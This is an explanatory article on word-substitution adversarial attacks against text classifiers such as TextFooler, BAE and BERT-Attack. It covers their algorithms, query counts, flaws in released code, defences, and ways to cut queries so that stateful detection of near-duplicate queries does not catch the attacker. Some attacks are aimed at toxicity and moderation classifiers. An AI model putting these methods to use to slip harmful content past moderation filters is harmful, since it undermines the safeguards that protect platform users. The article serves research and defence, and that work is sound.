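# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and whether their queries give them away

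## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and access by query

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms until a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, puts it in the wrong category, though a human reader would still classify it correctly. The attacker normally cannot see how the classifier works internally, so they find the words by trial and error, sending the classifier many slightly different versions of the text and noting each answer. These near-copies may reveal the attack, because whoever runs the classifier receives all of them.

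### Text classifiers and who gains from fooling them

A text classifier is a function that takes a text X and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction, F(X), is the class with the highest score. Examples include spam filters, detectors of toxic comments or fake news, and programs that sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones (sentiment analysis).

Many classifiers run as remote services, which receive a customer's text over the internet and return an answer. AWS's *Sentiment*, a documentation page for Amazon's Comprehend service, gives a sample answer with a verdict and four scores: 0.95 for "positive", 0.03 for "mixed" and about 0.01 each for "neutral" and "negative". OpenAI's free classifier for harmful content returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information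 for developers* (2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective, an older service that scores comments for toxicity. The classifier under attack is called the victim model, and a query is one text sent to it, together with the answer it returns.

The people with the most to gain from attacking a text classifier are those whose texts it keeps blocking. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical case: a platform's detector flags a hateful or misleading post, and the writer rewords it until the detector lets it through. Spammers have the same motive. Attackers might also profit from fooling classifiers used in finance. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) notes that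 sentiment models can inform trading decisions, so fooling one could trigger bad investments, but it reports no case of this. Developers also attack their own classifiers to find weaknesses before others do.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an altered text that meets three conditions. Let X be a text that the victim model classifies correctly, Y its correct label, and X′ the altered version. Then:

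1. The verdict changes: F(X′) ≠ F(X).
2. The two texts stay similar: Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε, where Sim is a function that scores similarity between 0 and 1 and ε is a minimum that the attacker sets.
3. A human would still give X′ the label Y.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known of these attacks. It sets out much the same conditions and adds that the altered text should read naturally. A program can check the classifier's verdict and the similarity score after every substitution. Checking the label a human would give requires people, so researchers show them a sample of the finished texts afterwards. Researchers disagree about how well the similarity score approximates human judgement.

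One review from the TextFooler experiments reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The victim model correctly labelled it negative. TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the model then labelled it positive. The new sentence is a little stiff but still clearly negative.

An attack makes sense only if the victim model classifies the original text correctly. Chai and colleagues point out that a user whose harmful post already passes the detector has no reason to change it. They also explain that attackers care about preserving meaning because a threat reworded into a pleasantry would pass the detector but would no longer be a threat.

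A classifier with two classes has only one possible wrong output, but when there are more classes, the attacker can accept any wrong class or require a particular one. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) call the second, stricter task a targeted attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*.

Character-level attacks tamper with spelling, for instance by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Sentence-level attacks rewrite the whole sentence, as when "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today". *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes word-level attacks, such as word substitution, as the most prevalent threat to working systems because they are both effective and stealthy.

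### Why text is harder to attack than images

Research on adversarial examples began with image classifiers, where the methods rely on pixels being numbers, which words are not. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel how fast the network's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then changes every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that increases the error. Chai and colleagues recount a famous case in which the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a picture of a panda a score of 57.7% for "panda" and then, after a change too small for people to notice, 99.3% for "gibbon".

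A word cannot be changed by a small amount, because nothing lies one per cent of the way from "contrived" to "engineered". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, conclude that the gradient with respect to a word does not exist and that a reader can see every change. Neural networks convert each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. An attacker can take small steps among those numbers, but Zhang and colleagues observe that the step usually ends at a point that belongs to no word. Replacing every word with a close neighbour does not help either, since the resulting sentence looks odd to any reader.

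It is also hard to measure how much a text has changed. For images, limiting the change to each pixel reasonably ensures that the picture still looks the same. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that there is no obvious comparable measure for two sentences. Counting changed words is not enough, because "rarely dull" and "often dull" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

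The attacker must still search a large space of possible substitutions. If each of the twelve words in the review above had five acceptable synonyms, there would be 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, versions of the sentence. An attacker who cannot look inside the victim model has to query it to learn which versions fool it.

### Levels of access

How much each question reveals depends on what comes back.

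An attacker with full access, called white-box access, has the model's parameters and gradients. A developer testing a model has this access, as does anyone attacking a model whose parameters are public. Gradients immediately show which words most affect the classification. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) reports an attack that uses gradients even though words can't be changed by small amounts, and that cuts one model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%.

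In a black-box attack, the attacker can send queries but cannot see the parameters, gradients or training data. With soft-label access, each query returns a score for every class. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues, a sentiment classifier labels a film review negative with 78.0% confidence. After five substitutions, including "horrific" for "terrible", it labels the review positive with 59.8% confidence. An attacker who sees the scores can try substitutions and keep only those that lower the negative score.

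Hard-label access returns only the predicted class. Most single substitutions leave that class unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell a useful change from a useless one. Hard-label attacks therefore tend to start from a text that is already misclassified. As *TextHacker* (2022) summarises it, the method in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) finds such a text by replacing many words at random, then works back towards the original.

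Amazon's and OpenAI's services provide scores, although Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *LBA*, a paper on hard-label attacks, that most real services do not. Microsoft's content-safety service falls in between. Its *QuickStart* describes severity levels of 0, 2, 4 and 6, or optionally every whole number from 0 to 7, so an attacker would see large changes but miss small ones. The claim in *LBA* is more plausible for someone posting on a forum, who learns at most whether the post stayed up. But if that person can find out which service the forum uses and open an account with it, they can get the scores.

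An attacker with no access to the victim model can prepare the text on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and hope that it fools the victim too. Often it does not. Jin and colleagues altered IMDB film reviews to fool each of three models in turn, then gave them to the other two, which still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly. On a task with much shorter texts, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was 49% to 68%. They had not designed these texts to transfer, so an attack designed for that purpose might do better. This approach is awkward for a defender because the search itself leaves no trace in the victim's records.

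### How researchers measure an attack

After-attack accuracy is the share of test texts that the victim model still classifies correctly once the attacker has altered them. Texts that it got wrong from the start count as wrong. Attack success rate leaves those out and gives the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a version that changes the verdict:

attack success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

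Jin and colleagues' attack cut a model's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3%, a success rate of 89.5 / 89.8, or 99.7%.

Perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changed, averaged over texts. In the review with the "engineered circumstances", the attack changed three of twelve words, or 25%, which is above the average of 14.9% for that model and dataset. The query count is the average number of queries per text, and the query budget is the most that an attack may make for one text. *PivotAttack* (2026) includes such a limit in its definition of the hard-label problem. Guo and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a low limit, which are that queries cost money and that many similar inputs may expose the attacker. In stateful detection, the operator looks for this similarity by storing past queries and comparing new ones with them.

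An attack's success rate, query budget and share of words changed have to be read together. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, TextFooler with at most 400 queries per IMDB review succeeded against the model BERT on 40% of the reviews and changed 3.1% of their words. With 1,000 queries it succeeded on 75% and changed 5.4%. The share of words changed probably rose because the larger budget let the attack succeed on harder reviews, which need more changes, and not because the attack became clumsier. For this reason, Guo and colleagues exclude attacks with much lower success rates when they compare the quality of the altered texts.

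### The usual datasets and victim models

Most experiments in this field use the same few collections of English text. Jin and colleagues reported the accuracies below, in per cent, for the standard test sets before any attack.

| Dataset | Task | Average words per text | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | film reviews, one sentence each: positive or negative | 20 | 79.9 | 82.2 | 85.8 |
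| AG News | news items: world, sports, business or science and technology | 43 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp | customer reviews: positive or negative | 152 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| IMDB | full film reviews: positive or negative | 215 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 92.2 |

The range of lengths is useful because a longer text takes more queries to search but offers more places to make a change. Alzantot and colleagues fooled their classifier on 97% of IMDB reviews, which they cut to 100 words, but on only 70% of texts averaging nine words in a different task. They attributed the difference to length.

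WordCNN is a convolutional network that slides windows of three, four and five words along the text to detect short phrases that help classify it. WordLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions, keeping a running summary. BERT is much larger, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters in the usual version. Google first trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of general text, and researchers then adapt it to each classification task.

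All three are old and, by the standards of late 2026, tiny, but researchers still commonly use them for comparison. Singh and colleagues used all three, as did Guo and colleagues, who added the language models LLaMA 2, Vicuna and GPT-4o. Under their smallest budgets, 50 queries for an MR review and 200 for a Yelp review, the hard-label attacks changed BERT's classification of 91% of the MR reviews and 97% of the Yelp reviews that it had classified correctly. For GPT-4o the figures were 72% and 51%. Larger models were not reliably safer. The attacks succeeded on 97% of the MR reviews against Vicuna, which has about 7 billion parameters, a higher rate than against BERT. The attacks on GPT-4o also altered the text more. Even the best of them changed a fifth of the words in an average MR review, so a human reader might not give the altered review the same label.

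## How TextFooler works and why it needs many queries

TextFooler is a soft-label attack, which means it uses the victim model's scores. It uses them first to find the words that most affect the classification, then to choose synonyms for those words, one at a time, until the classification changes. In Jin and colleagues' tests against BERT, it needed an average of 166 queries for a one-sentence film review and 4,403 for a long news article.

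### Ranking the words

To find out how much a word matters, TextFooler deletes it and queries the victim with the rest of the text. Let F_Y(X) be the score that the model gives the correct label Y, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the verdict stays the same after the deletion, the word's importance is the fall in the score:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the verdict to some other class Z, the importance also includes the rise in the score of Z:

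I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With only two classes, the extra term doesn't change the ranking of the words. The two scores add up to 1, so Z's score rises by exactly as much as Y's falls, and the second formula gives twice the value of the first. Deletions that change the prediction would rank above the others even without this doubling, because only they push Y's score below one half.

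With more classes, the order can change. Suppose that deleting one word from a sports report leaves "sports" at 0.40 and raises "world" to 0.45, while deleting another word leaves "sports" at 0.35 and the three other classes at about 0.22 each. The second deletion lowers the sports score further, but only the first changes the predicted class, so the extra term ranks that word first.

TextFooler ranks the words by importance and then removes stop words from this ranking. These are common words such as "the" and "when", and replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. The released program's stop words also include "no", "not", "never" and "without", according to the copy of the list in TextAttack, an open-source library that re-implements published attacks. Excluding these negations helps preserve meaning, because replacing one would often change the correct label too.

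In the published pseudocode, TextFooler filters out stop words only after ranking all the words, so it uses a query on every "the" and "of" in the text and then discards the result. An attacker could save these queries by filtering out stop words first.

### Choosing a replacement

TextFooler starts with the most important word and looks up as many as 50 possible synonyms for it. It finds them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The measure it uses is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, even if they are opposites like "good" and "bad". TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.

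A candidate must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word. Jin and colleagues chose this threshold and the limit of 50 candidates by experiment. A longer list or a lower threshold gives the attack more words to choose from, but the substitutes are less similar to the originals.

TextFooler next uses a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, to remove candidates of a different type from the original word. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original sentence using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. If the similarity is too low, it rejects the candidate. Without this similarity check, the attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise". The attacker can run both checks on their own computer, so neither requires any queries.

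TextFooler queries the victim with each version of the text that passes. What it does next depends on the answers:

- If any version changes the verdict, the attack chooses the one most similar to the original text and stops.
- If none does, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the score of the correct label and moves on to the next word.
- If no candidate reduces that score, it leaves the word as it was and moves on.

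The search is greedy: it takes the best option at each step and never revisits earlier choices. If it reaches the end of the list without changing the classifier's prediction, it fails after making about the maximum number of queries possible for that text.

The attack queries every remaining candidate for a word, even if the first one already changes the classifier's prediction. The extra queries let it choose the successful version closest in meaning to the original. They improve the quality of the text but not the success rate, so an attacker who wants to save time could skip them.

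The released program differs from this description, which affects anyone repeating the experiments. According to comments in TextAttack's code, the program's word-similarity threshold is 0.5, not 0.7, so it accepts looser synonyms. The sentence check is stricter because of a mistake. The program fails to divide the angle between the vectors representing the two sentences by π, so a threshold that would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees allows only about 29.

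TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Its sentence check compares only 15 words at a time and skips shorter texts, so it would have skipped the twelve-word review with the "engineered circumstances".

Both TextAttack and the published pseudocode compare each new version with the previous altered version, not with the original. Ten substitutions could therefore each pass the comparison even if the final text differs greatly from the original.

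### A worked example

For example, a victim model might score the review "The dull plot wastes a fine cast" as 0.92 negative and 0.08 positive, which takes one query. TextFooler then uses seven more queries to score the review with each of its seven words deleted in turn. The scores in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Negative score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.92 | 0.00 |
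| dull | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| wastes | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| a | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| fine | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| cast | 0.89 | 0.03 |

Deleting "wastes" changes the verdict to positive, so the second formula gives its importance as (0.92 − 0.44) + (0.56 − 0.08) = 0.96. Deleting "fine" makes the review look more negative, so its importance is below zero. With "the" and "a" removed, the order from most to least important is "wastes", "dull", "cast", "plot", "fine".

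Suppose TextFooler finds five synonyms for "wastes" in the embeddings. The part-of-speech check rejects "wasteful" and the sentence check rejects "litters". TextFooler queries the classifier with each of the other three, and the score for the negative class is 0.84 with "squanders", 0.75 with "underuses" and 0.69 with "misuses". The classifier still labels the text negative each time, so TextFooler keeps "misuses", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "dull".

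Three candidates for "dull" pass the checks. With "misuses" already in place, the score is 0.73 with "boring", 0.47 with "drab" and 0.41 with "muted". Both "drab" and "muted" change the model's label to positive. "Muted" lowers the score further, but TextFooler chooses "drab" because the sentence encoder gives that version a higher similarity to the original, 0.93 against 0.88. It returns "The drab plot misuses a fine cast".

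The attack changed two of the seven words and made 1 + 7 + 3 + 3 = 14 queries. The model's operator would have received the original review, seven copies each missing one word, three copies with a different verb, and three more with "misuses" and a different adjective.

### Counting the queries

In general, for a text of n words, the attack makes

Q = 1 + n + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m

queries, where m is the number of words for which it tries synonyms and c_j is the number of candidates it sends for the j-th of them. No c_j can exceed 50, so the total cannot exceed 1 + 51n. For a review of 20 words the ceiling is 1,021 queries.

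The average query counts that Jin and colleagues report for BERT are far below this ceiling. On MR, the average text has 20 words and the average attack took 166 queries. About 21 of these went to classifying the original text and ranking its words, leaving about 145 for candidates. TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words, or between three and four per review, so it sent roughly 43 candidates for every word it changed, close to the limit of 50. Either most of the candidates were sent to the victim model, or the attack often tried to replace words that it ended up leaving unchanged.

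On IMDB, TextFooler must have tested replacements for some words without finding one that helped the attack. An average review has 215 words and took 1,134 queries, 216 of them to score the original and rank its words. The other 918 queries tested candidate replacements. TextFooler tests at most 50 candidates per word, so it tried to replace at least 19 words, but it changed only about 13 (6.1% of 215).

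These figures are calculated from averages, so individual reviews may differ. Failed attacks may also account for part of the gap, because a failed attack goes through the entire list of words. The attack failed on about 15% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and these reviews raise the average number of queries if the average includes them.

It is not entirely clear which candidates require a query. In the pseudocode, the sentence check comes first, and only candidates that pass it reach the victim. But in the accompanying text, the attack gets scores for every candidate that passes the part-of-speech check. If the program ran that way, the sentence check saved no queries, though the limit of 50 per word still applies.

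The number of ranking queries depends only on the length of the text, while the number of queries for testing candidate words also depends on the victim model. On IMDB, TextFooler needed 524 queries against WordCNN and 666 against WordLSTM. Excluding the 216 queries for the original text and the ranking, it needed three times as many against BERT as against WordCNN (918 against 308), because it had to change more words before BERT misclassified the text.

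For long texts, the ranking alone may take more queries than an attacker can make. An average IMDB review needs 215 deletions before TextFooler tries its first synonym. This helps to explain why TextFooler fooled BERT on only 7.1% of IMDB reviews when *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limited it to 100 queries.

### The results of 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. These are their results for BERT:

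| Dataset | Average words per text | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

The attack success rate ranged from 80% on the fake news dataset to 93% on Yelp. WordCNN and WordLSTM did even worse than BERT on all five datasets, and WordCNN's accuracy on IMDB fell to zero. The table does not show whether people would still give the texts their original labels, though human raters mostly did in a small sample of MR reviews.

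Longer texts take more queries, but fewer per word. Attacking BERT took about 8.3 queries per word on MR and AG News and about 5 on the fake news articles. The attack does not have to replace a fixed share of the words to change the classifier's prediction, so in a long text it can leave most of its ranked list of words untried.

In the fake news task, the model has to tell real articles from fake ones. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake article real, which is what someone spreading false stories needs to do. The table combines both directions, so the success rate for this attacker was presumably lower than 80%.

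Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with earlier attacks. On IMDB reviews, it succeeded slightly more often than the attack by Alzantot and colleagues and changed 5.1% of the words instead of 14.7%. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, object that the two attacks used different rules for which substitutions to allow. TextFooler filtered its candidates with a sentence encoder, while the older attack used a language model to score how natural the wording was. Looser rules give an attack more versions of the text to choose from, which raises its success rate whatever search method it uses, so the comparison does not show which search method is better.

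Undefended BERT is no safer today. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) reports results for TextAttack's version of TextFooler on SST-2, another collection of single-sentence film reviews. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 6.3% with an average of only 87 queries. On SUBJ, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 25.3% and the attack needed 190 queries.

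### What the ranking queries buy

To test whether the ranking is worth the queries it takes, Jin and colleagues removed it and let the attack pick words at random, keeping everything else the same, including the share of words changed. The random version was far less effective against BERT. It left accuracy at 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% for the full version. On AG News the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%, and on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one short sentence follows from another, they were 59.2% and 4.0%.

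On MR, three or four well-chosen substitutions fooled BERT on 87% of the reviews it had classified correctly, while the same number of random ones fooled it on 21%. BERT's classification evidently depends on a few words. Ranking the words in a 20-word review takes 20 queries, about an eighth of the total, and without this ranking the attack mostly fails.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the random version, since a real attacker does not have to stop after three or four words. Yoo and colleagues ran a similar test with no limit on the number of changes. They took synonyms either from counter-fitted embeddings, with a much stricter threshold of 0.9, or from HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings that offers far more substitutes. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp reviews. "Full search" means that the attack skips the ranking and tries every substitute for every word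 before each change.

| Order in which the attack tries words | Embeddings: success (%) | Embeddings: queries | Embeddings: words changed (%) | HowNet: success (%) | HowNet: queries | HowNet: words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7 | 189 | 6.9 | 91.9 | 364 | 5.1 |
| Random | 29.9 | 61 | 8.2 | 72.3 | 279 | 7.5 |
| Ranked by gradient | 33.2 | 55 | 6.2 | 77.6 | 189 | 5.6 |
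| Full search | 39.5 | 810 | 3.4 | 93.2 | 3,668 | 2.5 |

Yoo and colleagues averaged the number of queries over successful attacks only. They averaged the share of words changed over the texts that every method altered successfully.

With the strict embeddings, trying words in random order instead of ranking them by importance lowers the success rate by less than four points and uses a third of the queries. Few candidates pass the threshold, so trying an unimportant word takes few queries, while the ranking takes one query per word whatever the threshold is. With HowNet, random order lowers the success rate by almost 20 points and saves only a quarter of the queries. In both cases, random order changes more words, and each extra change may spoil the meaning or make the text read oddly.

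The ranking mainly helps the attacker change fewer words. Whether it also saves queries depends on the text and how many synonyms are available. Yoo and colleagues found that the ranked attack succeeded more often than one that replaced words in random order, except at the smallest query budgets, where the random order did better because it could start replacing words immediately. An attacker who mainly wants to avoid sending many similar texts might reasonably skip the ranking and accept more changed words.

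The gradient row gives an idea of how many more queries an attacker needs without access to the model. With the embeddings, an attacker with white-box access had almost the same success rate as one who ranked words by deletion, but needed 55 queries instead of 189. Most of the extra queries go to finding out which words matter without seeing inside the model.

Ranking by deletion takes far fewer queries than a full search, though. If a text has W words with up to T substitutes each, the full search may need W × T queries for each word it changes, so its total grows with W² × T. The ranked attack goes through the list once, so its total grows with W × T. On Yelp with HowNet, the ranked attack needed a tenth of the queries, and its success rate was only 1.3 points lower. The full search can need fewer queries on very short texts. On SNLI with the strict embeddings, it needed 7 and the ranked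 attack needed 22.

Liu and colleagues criticise the ranking because deleting a word also changes the context of the words around it, so the fall in the score is an unreliable measure of what that word contributed. They also object that TextFooler ranks the words only once, on the original text, although every substitution changes what the remaining words contribute. Their own attack ranks the words again in each of ten rounds, deliberately replaces too many, and then puts back the originals that matter least. This is practical because they run the search on surrogate models, which they can query as often as they like.

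The results of Yoo and colleagues support part of this criticism. Replacing each word with a placeholder, which preserves the sentence's shape, worked no better than deleting it. But when they used a ranking that also considers how much each word's best substitute lowers the score, the success rate against BERT on MR with HowNet rose from 53.6% to 73.6%. Deletion had evidently missed words worth attacking. Because the better ranking had to test the substitutes first, the average attack took 205 queries instead of 59.

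### Training on the altered texts

One defence is adversarial training, which means including such texts in the model's training data. Jin and colleagues tried this in what they describe as a preliminary experiment. They ran TextFooler on the training texts of MR and SNLI and added the altered versions that fooled BERT to the training data, with their original labels. They then retrained BERT and attacked the new model.

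Retraining the classifier on altered texts helped only a little. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change more words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR. The gain was probably small because the training data covered only a tiny share of the possible altered texts, and TextFooler does not reuse its old ones. It queries the retrained model to find out which words that model relies on, then searches for new substitutions.

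Training on more altered texts does not solve the problem. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* describes an experiment on SST-2 with up to four altered versions of every training text. Robustness improved at first, then levelled off at around three or four versions per text. Four kinds of adversarial training more elaborate than this left BERT with an accuracy of between 8% and 13% under TextFooler, compared with 6.3% with no defence.

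Other defences have done much better. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares a dozen of them on IMDB reviews. Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy was 10.3% with no defence, 45.3% with the best form of adversarial training and 84.4% with a defence called Text-CRS. The paper's own method reached 90.6%, close to its accuracy of 92.1% on unaltered reviews. It penalises a model during training if small changes to its input could cause large changes in its output. It was much less effective on S4, a different type of network, which got only 52.6% right under attack. The tests on BERT used TextFooler with its standard settings, so they don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

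A defence that only partly works still makes the attack use more queries. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* proposes removing the dominant pattern from the model's internal representation of each text. With this defence, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler was 30.4%, so the attack still succeeded on two thirds of the reviews the model had classified correctly. But the average number of queries rose from 87 to 134, and each additional query gives the operator another near-copy of the review to notice.

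## Other word-substitution attacks and how they differ

TextFooler belongs to a large family of attacks that share many of their parts. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, explain how that library builds every attack from four components:

- The goal defines success. For a classifier, this is usually any wrong class.
- The constraints are rules that an altered text must satisfy, such as a minimum similarity to the original.
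- The source of candidate words supplies possible replacements. The library calls this the transformation.
- The search method decides which altered texts to send to the victim and which to develop further.

The library included 16 published attacks in 2020. Morris and colleagues observe that a new attack often reuses older components and adds only one or two new ones. The table lists seven attacks with the settings used in the library's versions. All seven count any wrong class as a success, leave stop words unchanged and change each word at most once.

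| Attack | Candidate words | Other constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | 8 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | word distance, language-model score, at most 20% of words changed | genetic algorithm |
| TextBugger (2018) | misspellings and 5 neighbours in embeddings | sentence angle up to 36° | greedy, ranked |
| PWWS (2019) | synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database | none | greedy, ranked |
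| TextFooler (2019) | 50 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | word similarity, part of speech, sentence angle up to 29° | greedy, ranked |
| Particle swarm attack (2019) | words with the same meaning labels in HowNet | none | particle swarm |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | 48 suggestions from BERT, with the original word left in place | sentence angle up to 78°, at most 40% of words changed | greedy, ranked |
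| BAE (2020) | 50 suggestions from BERT, with the original word hidden | part of speech, sentence angle up to 21° | greedy, ranked |

The sentence angle is the angle between the vectors that the Universal Sentence Encoder produces for the two texts. The library's limits are in two units, converted here to degrees. A smaller angle is a stricter limit.

### Where the candidate words come from

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet and can also swap the names of people, places and organisations. To replace a name, it picks the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class, so the attacker needs a collection of labelled texts. Ren and colleagues argue that such a swap changes the meaning only slightly. That may be true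 of a film review, but changing the country in a news report changes what it reports.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) finds substitutes with HowNet rather than WordNet, which has few synonyms for most words and none for many. HowNet labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. On SST-2, this gave an average of 11.0 substitutes per word, compared with 3.1 from WordNet and 3.3 from embeddings filtered by a language model.

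Some of these substitutes are not synonyms. For "pie" in one review, there were no substitutes in WordNet but more than 60 in HowNet, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues count many of them as appropriate. Replacing "pie" with "popcorn" may well leave a review's sentiment unchanged, but it changes what the review describes.

Embeddings and dictionaries also don't take the rest of the sentence into account, so they might yield "broke" as a substitute for "poor" in a complaint about poor service. Two attacks from 2020 avoid this by getting candidates from BERT, which was trained to predict missing words from the surrounding text. The attacker runs their own copy of BERT, so generating candidates takes no queries to the victim.

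*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word to be replaced and takes BERT's 50 most likely words for the gap. These words fit the sentence but may have the wrong meaning, because BERT has no access to the hidden word. In "the food was good", for example, "bad" fits just as well. BAE uses a part-of-speech check and the sentence encoder to remove such candidates. However, the library's version of BAE uses the encoder to compare 15 words at a time and skips this check for shorter texts, so none of its constraints would stop it from replacing "good" with "bad" in this sentence.

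*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest substitutes while leaving the original word in place. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog", but with "cat" visible its suggestions tend to be closer in meaning. This also saves computation, because BERT can produce suggestions for every position by processing the text once. BERT can still suggest antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes them with a synonym dictionary.

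*A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) finds candidate substitutes by giving BERT both the complete sentence and a copy with the word to be replaced left out. The rest of the attack closely follows TextFooler, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of the candidates. On MR, the attack reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy to 10.7%, only slightly lower than TextFooler's 11.5%, but it added about half as many grammatical errors. Candidates that fit the context seem to improve the quality of the text more than the attack's success rate.

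BAE can also insert words, and this accounts for much of its strength against BERT. When it only replaced words, BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 44.1%, compared with 30.7% for TextFooler in the same tests. When it could replace a word and then insert another beside it, accuracy fell to 19.2%. In one insertion-only example, the positive review "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which BERT labelled negative.

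### Misspellings and commercial services

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, combine word substitution with misspelling. For each important word, their attack tries five kinds of change:

- inserting a space
- deleting a letter
- swapping two neighbouring letters
- replacing a letter with a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard
- replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in an embedding

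The attack keeps the change that most lowers the score of the correct label. Misspellings work because many classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and treat "fo0lish" as an unknown word. Capital letters can also matter, and one successful attack included changing "no" to "No". Ren and colleagues object that a spell-checker placed before the classifier could easily undo common misspellings.

TextBugger also saves queries by ranking sentences before words. It sends each sentence to the victim separately, discards those that do not receive the same label as the whole text, and starts with the highest-scoring one. It then deletes words one at a time within that sentence only. For a ten-sentence review, it makes ten queries before it starts deleting words, while TextFooler begins by deleting every word in the review, one at a time.

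On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded 70.1% of the time against Google's commercial sentiment classifier, 97.1% against IBM's, and 100% against Microsoft's and Amazon's. It changed between 1.2% and 8.6% of the words on average. An attack took about 5 seconds per review on Amazon's service and 99 on IBM's. The paper gives times instead of query counts, so it is unclear how many near-copies each company received. The companies told the researchers that they would fix the problem in their next versions, so these results may not apply to the current services.

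### How much the constraints matter

Unequal constraints distort comparisons beyond the one between TextFooler and the genetic attack. The library's version of BERT-Attack allows an angle of up to 78° between the embeddings of the original and altered sentences, while its version of BAE allows only 21°. PWWS and the particle swarm attack do not limit this angle.

Li, Ma and colleagues report that BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. It changed fewer words (4.4% against 6.1%) and made fewer queries (454 against 1,134). Subtracting the queries used to rank words leaves about 238 for testing candidates, against 918 for TextFooler. BERT-Attack stops as soon as a candidate succeeds, but this only saves queries on the last word it changes, so most of the saving must have come from testing fewer candidates per word or fewer words. BERT's suggestions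 may be better, but a looser sentence check would also help by letting through stronger substitutes.

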